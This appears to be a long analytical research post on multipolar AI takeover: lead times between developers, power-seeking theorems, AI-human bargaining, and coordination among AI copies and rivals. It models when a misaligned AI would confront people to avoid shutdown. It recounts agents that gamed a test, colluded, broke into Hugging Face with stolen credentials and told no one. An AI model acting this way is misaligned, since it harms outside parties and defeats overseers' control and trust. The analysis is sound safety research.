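The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Another 17 models had taken the top place by June 2026, and none held it for more than 98 days. The median was about seven weeks.

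These figures measure how long each model led, so they understate how long one company stays ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, which kept the company on top for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

The leading AI models are months ahead of their followers. Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026. That method treats an open model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the gap is six months. The 8-point difference in scores suggests a gap of nearly seven months, since Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by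 14 points a year since September 2024. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The true gaps are probably larger. Developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* uses private tests to estimate that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

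Followers close these gaps partly by copying, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* raises it as a way Chinese and open-model companies might compete with frontier developers. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a developer can protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

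Stealing a model's weights would be more drastic, because the thief would need only enough computers to run the finished system. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the lag would shrink to the time between the end of training and the theft. But the thief's AI would be a copy of the leader's, with the same goals and faults, so it might not oppose the original.

Staff who change employers take less with them, mostly knowledge of which methods worked and which failed. That saves a follower some expensive experiments. But the leader's reputation also helps it recruit, so staff movement can lengthen a lead as well as shorten it.

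Using any of these gaps as the model's lag would be a mistake. The lag is the time between two AIs starting a takeoff that ends with the ability to disable the other, while a benchmark gap is the time between two models getting similar scores on tests that people chose for other reasons. The choice of tests can even decide who is ahead. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model, while Epoch AI's analysis, which ran to the same month, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in front. Epoch AI can rank a model only once the model has enough public scores, and it notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models. The newsletter Interconnects suspected that Artificial Analysis's index was somewhat unrepresentative when it showed open models unusually close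 to closed ones.

The model is also very sensitive to the lag. In the example, the leader's chance of ending up alone was 0.003 with a 15-day lag, but it rises to almost 1 with a lag of seven weeks, the median time that an AI model stays on top of Epoch AI's index. An error of a few weeks can reverse the answer, and benchmarks can't measure the lag that precisely. If AI ability jumps because one developer makes a discovery that the others don't, we may learn very little from today's gaps about the lag after the jump.

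### Whether leads widen when AI does the research

In his post on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo also estimated how long a lead would be enough. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that a great power thirty years ahead of the rest in the industrial era could have conquered the world. New kinds of warship, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At ten to a hundred times that speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and he thought leads of that length were reasonably common. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be running the companies.

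In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the part of his argument about keeping such a lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with thirty ideas that its rival lacks is three months ahead if the rival finds ten ideas a month, but only nine days ahead if faster research lets the rival find a hundred a month.

He illustrated this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The cars represent projects that keep all their ideas secret. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would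 be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century.

Treating the cars as identical is the same assumption as setting takeoff times equal in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. A rival that follows the same path after a fixed delay never falls further behind in time, however steep the path becomes. Complete secrecy can therefore stop a lead from shrinking, but the leader needs a separate advantage to lengthen it. Kokotajlo mentions better access to talent and investment, data from more users, and lobbying for rules that keep competitors out.

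A lead that stays constant may still be enough, because attacks and defences get faster as AIs improve, and the lead the first AI needs, *A* − *D*, gets shorter. Whether the lead holds depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from inside the company. If most of it comes from public research, the lead shrinks along with the attack time, and the leader gains little. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably reach a decisive strategic advantage.

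AI that does AI research could raise that share, since the leader would have researchers that nobody else had. A reader of Kokotajlo's review argued that research might also speed up far more than methods of stealing it, making secrets easier to hoard than in earlier technological revolutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking.

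The public record for 2026 gives only weak evidence that leads are already widening. The average gap between open and closed models rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The frontier has not visibly sped up. On Epoch AI's scores, the top model gained about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the trend since 2024. Steady progress doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because each point may be harder to gain than the last.

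AI models are uneven in the abilities that research requires. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models could work on their own for weeks to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, with the best scoring 56%. It found little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. An AI that writes good code but doesn't learn from its failed experiments would speed up its developer's research without taking it over.

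None of these scores measures how much an unreleased AI helps its developer's research. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when selected partners were already using it to find software flaws, and the public got its first model of that class in June. For about two months, Anthropic had a model that most of its competitors' researchers could not study, copy or use.

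## Whether the pull towards power depends on having no rivals

A long lead gives an AI the chance to take power, but a takeover story also needs a reason for the AI to take that chance. The usual reason is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom, who gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, concluded that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue such means.

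People often use the thesis to support both the claim that power is useful for most goals and the different claim that seizing power is the best move. Money is useful to almost everyone, yet few people would gain by robbing a bank, because banks have guards and most people can earn money in other ways. Whether seizing power is the best move depends on the chance of success, how bad failure would be, and what the agent would get if it didn't try. People and other AIs affect all three.

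Philosophers have questioned the step from "power is valuable for many different goals" to "AIs will seek power." Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that make this step. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that the idea may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

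### One agent in a world that does not react

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the first claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and a set of actions that move an agent between them, sometimes randomly. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. A discount factor sets how much future rewards count, so at 0.99 a reward one step later is worth 99% of the same reward now. An agent's power in a state is, roughly, the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

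Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, and the right path leads to a room from which the robot can go to any of three places and stay there. The robot cares only about where it ends up. If each of the four end points has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best reward available averages 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so going right gives the robot more power. Going right is also best for three-quarters of the possible reward functions, because each end point is equally likely to have the highest reward.

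The argument doesn't need random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers to the four end points. The highest number falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the other three end points in 18. Turner and colleagues reassign rewards in this way to prove similar results for much larger worlds. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other end points. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

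Even a lone agent doesn't always do best by seeking more power. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one branch leads to three end points and the other leads to only two of them. The first branch gives more power, but the second is better for two-thirds of reward functions, because an agent that prefers one of the two shared end points reaches it sooner that way.

The theorems cover optimal policies, which trained AI systems rarely have, in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They also count every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. More importantly for the lone-agent scenario, the theorems can include other people only as part of the environment, with fixed chances of doing one thing or another. Nobody adapts to the agent, for example by locking the right-hand door after seeing the robot approach it. Turner and colleagues conjecture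 that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022) added a second agent in *Instrumental convergence* and in an earlier experiment in the same series. One agent represented a person and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best response. The two agents' rewards were unrelated, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

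Harris and Suo calculated how much power each agent had in every combination of positions, then measured how closely the two agents' power was correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that both agents valued the same positions equally. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation was about −0.5, even though the agents could pass through each other. To raise it to zero, they had to give the agents partly similar goals, with a correlation of about 0.2 between their rewards.

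Each agent's reward depended on where both of them stood, so they could interfere with each other without touching. An AI at the centre of the grid had more influence over which combinations of positions occurred. If the human's reward had depended only on its own square, an AI that couldn't block it would have had no effect on that reward.

Harris and Suo then used a maze with 31 open squares and added a rule that the agents could not share a square, so that one could block the other. The correlations between the agents' power were:

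| Discount factor | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents but made it worse between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents each lost options when they were next to each other, so both preferred to keep apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Being able to do this became valuable fairly abruptly when the discount factor rose above 0.9.

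These experiments suggest that two agents can conflict over positions even if their goals are unrelated. But the AI always has the advantage, because the human learned its policy before the AI became capable and never changes it. This setup includes the lone-agent scenario's assumption that people react too late. A human agent that learned as quickly as the AI might stay out of the corridor, or block the AI first.

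### When a self-interested AI would fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, moved from positions in a maze to a decision about whether to fight. His AI earns one unit of reward per step, and people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. It can instead confront them, at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can ever shut it down. If the discount factor is *γ*, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) and confronting is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. A misaligned AI that cares only about its own reward therefore confronts people if

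*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the AI would fight if doing so reduced its reward by less than 48.75 steps' worth (99 − 50.25). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would fight only if the reduction were less than about 3.74 steps' worth. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not fight even if fighting did not reduce its reward at all. Saklakov treats an aligned AI as one whose reward falls so much when it harms people or seizes power that it never fights.

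Saklakov argues that if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, there is no stable peace, because people can anticipate its choice and would shut it down first. If it would lose something by fighting, peace is possible but not guaranteed, since a side that expects to be attacked may still attack first.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and his result depends heavily on this. Suppose the far-sighted AI in his first example uses up nothing in attempting a takeover, but gets nothing if it fails. It would need a chance of success above about 51% (50.25/99) to prefer making the attempt. Other AIs that helped people defend themselves could push its chance below that, even if its goals were just as misaligned.

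Rivals could also keep an AI at risk after it had defeated people. If they kept its risk of shutdown at 1% per step, a free and certain takeover would be worth 49.75, slightly less than cooperating. But rivals can make cooperation less attractive. If they raised the AI's risk from 1% to 5% per step while it waited, cooperating would be worth only 16.8, and a takeover that ended all risk would be worth attempting with a 17% chance of success. Rivals can therefore strengthen or weaken the pull towards confrontation and affect when an AI would strike.

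Saklakov discussed the case of several AIs but did not model it. He suggested that two misaligned AIs might cooperate against people or compete, and that people might try to play them off against each other. He conjectured that a single AI with nothing to lose by fighting could destabilise the whole system, so every advanced AI would need a reason not to fight. That is plausible if any one of them could win alone. But if the others could stop it, the attacker would have something to lose, and the number of AIs would affect whether it had a reason to attack.

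### Why most conflicts do not end in war

Saklakov's AI can fight or cooperate, but it can't negotiate. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* adds bargaining, using a model by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each side then expects to get 40% from war, so both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%.

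More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is *w* and war destroys a share *d* of the resources, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between *w*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) to war. An AI with a 30% chance of winning would do better to accept 30% of the resources than to fight for all of them. So an AI might not go to war even if its goals conflict with ours and it has a real chance of winning.

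The argument fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thought it had a 70% chance, each would expect to get 56% of what is at stake by going to war, and no deal could give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs, because they have never fought a war to learn from, an AI's test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and many people may assume that AI will always be docile.

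A deal can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose people and an AI must divide the same amount of resources this year and next. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, and war would destroy 20% of the resources each year. If people fight now, they can expect 72% of the resources in each year, or 144% of one year's resources in total. If they wait, the AI could offer them everything this year, but next year it would accept no deal that left them more than 28%, for a total of 128%, so they would do better to attack now. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 30% to 80%, fighting now would give people 112% and waiting could give them up to 136%, so a deal would still be possible.

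Goldstein adds that some deals would change which side is stronger. Letting an AI improve itself a little makes it a little more dangerous, and an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. He suggests measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth. A war would also be hard to limit, because AIs may have no cities or civilians, and so no obvious reason to agree to spare ours.

Goldstein argues that his analysis applies equally to one superintelligent AI, many copies acting together, or a union of different AIs, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. The equations are the same in each case, but their inputs depend on how many independent AIs there are. A rival that might join the human side lowers an AI's chance of winning a war and increases the losses from fighting one. Goldstein also limits the model to AIs of roughly human-level power,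 since people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. The model therefore doesn't cover the lone superintelligence of the classic stories.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed making peace more valuable by giving AIs economic rights. They argue that by default people and misaligned AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Many small trades over a long period could then be worth more to each side than victory, whereas a right not to be needlessly harmed would change little.

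We can use Saklakov's model to estimate how much trade would make cooperation the AI's better choice. In his first example, with a takeover that always succeeds and reduces the AI's payoff by one unit, confronting is worth 98 and cooperating 50.25. If a takeover would end trade, trade would have to raise the AI's income by about 95%. If legal protection also cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 without any trade, and trade would need to add only about 8%. Rights could therefore encourage cooperation largely by making shutdown less likely, but they would also reduce people's ability to stop a dangerous AI.

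Salib answers the objection that a very capable AI would have no use for human workers by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at everything if your own time is better spent elsewhere. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers, and had too few chips, might use every chip for that and have people maintain its servers, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine it could easily invent. He accepts that this depends on what the AI is short of. If the cheapest way for it to get more electricity were to cover the Earth in solar panels, people would be in its way.

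Critics also point out that developers can copy AI workers, unlike human workers, whenever there are chips to run them. The supply of AI labour could therefore grow until no job paid enough for a person to live on, even though comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile.

Contracts also need someone to enforce them. A misaligned AI could trade honestly while it was weak, use its property to grow stronger, and break its contracts once it could win without much loss. This is the commitment problem again, and it is worst when one AI is far stronger than everyone else. If other AIs also owned property and relied on the same courts, an AI that broke its contracts would risk losing their trade and provoking them to defend the system, unless they had agreed with it to divide up humans' property.

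## When many AIs amount to one agent

Other AIs can deter a misaligned AI, or defend a legal system against it, only if they act separately from it. We can't tell from the number of systems whether they do, because a thousand copies of one model might compete with each other, and two models from rival companies might make the same choice for the same reason.

I. J. Good thought that whether closely connected machines counted as one or several was "a matter of definition". The researcher Kaj Sotala, who blogs as xuenay (2016), treated it as a matter of degree. He saw no clear line between a group of collaborating AIs and one AI with many subunits if the AIs share information so fully that several can process the same data. The line is clearer if each AI has developed its own concepts and has to translate what it receives from the others.

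AIs that share information may still have different goals. Sotala therefore distinguished AIs with different goals from AIs with shared goals, and thought shared goals were most likely when one actor creates all the AIs. A group with shared goals might coordinate far better than people do, so it could be formidable even if none of its members were superintelligent.

Identical copies of an AI are natural allies if their goal is about the state of the world, but not if each copy's goal is about its own results. Suppose a company runs two copies of a trading AI for two clients and tells each copy to earn as much as possible for its own client. The copies would compete for the same bargains. If both instead wanted there to be as many paperclips as possible, neither would care which of them made the paperclips.

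### Copies, versions and competitors

Instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers set by training. They differ only in their instructions and in what has happened to them since they started running. If training left the model with a hidden goal, all of its instances probably have it, although some may never encounter a situation that brings it out.

Successive versions of a model share a developer and usually much of their training data, but further training can change the model's goals. An older version might then have a reason to resist being replaced or to try to pass its goals on.

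Models from different developers don't share weights, but they may still have the same faults if their developers trained them in similar ways. Shared faults make it more likely that two AIs are both misaligned, but they don't give the AIs a common goal. Whether AIs with different goals would cooperate anyway is a separate question.

### The argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

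He assumed training would take 10<sup>30</sup> basic calculations and running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. The training hardware could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If a copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would still be 30 million of them. The copies could also find ways to run more copies on the same hardware and earn money to rent more.

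Karnofsky's argument drops the classic picture's single mind far beyond human ability, but it still relies heavily on the copies acting as one, because 300 million copies that didn't coordinate would just be a workforce. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and left the reason for later posts.

He discussed the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, which would create a balance of power. He replied that if AIs as a whole have different goals from people and are willing to work together, it doesn't matter who owns each AI, and we should compare the total number and resources of AIs with those of humans. He compared the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to rise together. This shows what would follow if AIs coordinated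 across companies, but it doesn't make that coordination any more likely.

He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. If few AIs were running and computing power were plentiful, one AI that got free could rent servers through human allies, copy itself, and meet little competition. In this version, the lone agent of the classic stories creates the army. The army's unity is also easiest to explain in this version, because a single AI has chosen to make every copy.

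### One chance or twenty

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that humanity is probably better off if many advanced AIs survive than if one defeats all the others. They ask readers to imagine that each new advanced AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats the rest, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives, the law of large numbers implies that about 10% of them will be aligned, and people will have advocates.

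The law of large numbers requires the cases to be at least partly independent. If each of 20 independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If the 20 are copies of one model, or share whatever decides their alignment, they are all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance stays at 10%. If they come from three developers, and alignment is independent between developers but the same within each, the chance is 27%. By this measure, Karnofsky's 300 million copies count as one AI, although they would be a vast workforce.

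Independence helps less if a single aligned AI is too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and the size of that critical mass changes the answer:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | Chance if all 20 are independent | Chance if all 20 are alike |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 88% | 10% |
| at least 3 | 32% | 10% |
| at least 5 | 4% | 10% |

In both columns, an average of two of the 20 AIs are aligned. Independence makes a few aligned AIs much more likely and many aligned AIs much less likely. So varied AIs offer better odds if a few defenders can hold off the rest, while similar AIs do if defenders need nearly equal strength.

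### How alike different models are

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AIs would probably be about equally well aligned with one another. He expected developers to deploy many copies of a few models, because training a model costs far more than running it, and he expected later developers to imitate whatever had worked for the first. Aligned and misaligned AIs would then rarely exist side by side, and the 20 AIs in the example would amount to something closer to one independent chance than to 20.

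Today's industry fits much of this description. The leading developers train on similar text, use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of several hundred language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across developers. These are errors of knowledge and reasoning, though, so they don't show that the models have the same goals.

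There is also evidence that some traits stay within a model family. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but not if the two had started from different base models. Copying a competitor's outputs may therefore transmit fewer of its traits than fine-tuning the same base model does, at least through outputs that seem unrelated to them. Outputs that openly express a goal could still pass it on.

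Hubinger's claim is hardest to test on the most important kind of misalignment, because a model that hides its aims would look aligned in any comparison. Better evidence comes from what models do when they have a reason to misbehave and think they can.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents had such a reason. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into software by using a specified flaw. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code to prove it had succeeded, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The test's developers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in, which they had not intended.

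OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days examining the records of about 1,300 agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the main collaboration to an agent that had decided, after hours of work, that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, found that it could leave text there for them to see, and asked for help. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

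The agents quickly worked out how to compute the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed a grader would check how they got the codes, so they set out to fool the grader. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and any agent could have passed by submitting the computed code.

The agents' cooperation grew more organised over the next two days. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Some of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work to others. They agreed on ways to claim a job, ask others to wait, and veto a plan.

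On July 10 an agent found login credentials that people had left exposed online for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents sought records there that might show how the grader worked. Early on July 11 one of them gained access to the company's systems, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, with about 700 joining in all. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

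The attack faded after a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, and OpenAI realised a week later that the attackers had probably been its own agents.

### What held the agents together

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. We can't conclude that Sol was less willing to join, because the proportions also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

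Being copies probably helped. The messages were very terse, yet Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand them immediately, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Their training mattered too. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration among agents while agents were already leaving each other notes. In May, an agent missing a file it needed wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Later copies may have learned from such episodes that looking for other agents is useful.

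Each agent had its own task and score, like the two trading AIs with different clients. If they had cared only about their scores, we would expect them to take what was useful from the board and contribute little. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Some agents even volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result.

This was less selfless than it looks, because many volunteers already expected the grader to disqualify them, and others used that expectation to pressure them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then wrote in its private reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another removed its experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its own result was too high.

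The agents also had problems that a single mind would not. One accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted, after which some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who they were. Another found that someone had changed shared work it had asked everyone to leave alone, and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague. The agents on the board were about as loosely integrated as the corporations that Bostrom would not count as one intellect, but united enough to carry out the attack.

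Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as showing interest in the grader and 21 as showing interest in helping their peers. An agent could show both, and the researchers did not check the labels closely. On this evidence, the agents mainly wanted to pass a test and were not trying to take control from people. Their unity had much to do with the obstacle they shared and their shared mistaken belief about it.

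### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board but took no part in the attack, most of them probably because of timing. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of those joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. The other 450 or so non-participants had either stopped running before the attack or found the board only shortly before it began or later. Many agents on the board in its first days had small budgets and used them up early.

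Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Some agents kept working on their own tasks. Others joined but set limits. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

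None of them told a human. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

This is relevant to the earlier example, where there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 AIs is aligned. Here, at least one agent refused to take part, as its developer would have wanted, and the attack went ahead without it. To protect people, an aligned AI must also notice what the others are doing, have some way to warn or stop them, and choose to use it.

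### Beyond one set of copies

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found secret keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of an internal OpenAI service. Their model had also gone through different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The later agents didn't need to share the earlier agents' goals or be in contact with them to benefit from their work, so separate AIs can add to one another's power without any agreement.

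Both models came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from the episode whether a competitor's agents would have done the same. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for its public products. Still, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Correlated alignment was also a problem for the investigation itself. Most of the records were many millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to spell out that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The researchers caught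 none of the analysing agents lying, but were not confident that they would have. Checking the analysis with another developer's model would have made the two readings more independent, provided that model did not have the same blind spots.

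## Whether AIs from rival developers would unite against people

Copies of one model may act together because training gave them the same goals. AIs from rival developers would probably want different things, so they would need another reason to join forces. The best-known argument that they would find one is in Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

Items 34 and 35 of the list concern worlds with many AIs. Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity. He thought the natural equilibrium, a state that no party gains by leaving, was for the twenty to cooperate with each other but not with people, so people couldn't stay safe by playing AIs off against each other. In his example, an AI that secretly aims to make staples designs tiny machines, and another that secretly aims to make paperclips checks the designs. The checker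 might still approve a dangerous design if the designer had bound itself to share half the universe in return.

The argument needs five claims:

1. None of the AIs has goals that include our interests.
2. Each AI expects more from a joint takeover than from fighting the others or staying under human control.
3. The AIs can make agreements and rely on one another to keep them.
4. People can't take part in those agreements.
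5. People can't offer any of the AIs a better deal, or make a takeover too risky.

AIs with different goals can still gain from an alliance. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If the AIs remove people and toss a coin for the universe, each gets 1/2 on average. The coin toss gains them nothing only if each hates the other's victory as much as it wants its own, because losing is then worth −1 and the toss averages 0, the same as shutdown.

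But an AI could also gain by allying with people. If people could credibly offer one AI 60% of the universe for help against the other, it would prefer that to the coin toss. Because an AI could gain from either alliance, who sides with whom depends mostly on whether AIs can trust each other more than they and people can trust one another.

### Agreements between programs

Game theorists have studied this kind of trust with a prisoner's dilemma that two players face only once. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players then defect and get 1 each.

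In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. A program can cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

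His program refuses to cooperate with one that differs by a single character, so it suits copies better than rivals. Later versions tolerate differences. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and showed that two such programs find the proof even if different people wrote them. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version uses simulation instead of proof. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and does the same. Two such programs always end up cooperating, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and the rest copy it. A program that always defects averages 1.2 against Oesterheld's (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), compared with 3 for cooperating.

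These programs enforce a deal, but the AIs would still have to bargain over its terms. Tennenholtz's method can support any split that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone, including very unequal splits.

Today's neural networks don't meet the requirements. Each AI would need the other's weights, which the leading developers keep secret, and reading trillions of numbers doesn't show how a model will behave the way reading a ten-line program does. An AI that had the weights could run them on a test case, but the result would also depend on the other AI's instructions, memory and tools. It would also have to be sure that the same weights would make the real decision. The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI’s* (2022) raises this last doubt and adds that an AI's values probably won't reduce to an explicit formula.

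Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require AIs to know each other's exact code, since he allowed that they could reason about what it probably is. Some writers go further and expect superintelligences to predict one another without communicating, because better reasoners should converge on the same methods. Even if they did, there could be many possible deals, and AIs that had never talked would all have to pick the same one.

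### Merging, and a successor that everyone trusts

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that AIs might merge instead of only making agreements. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but managers and staff may not serve the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue both their goals.

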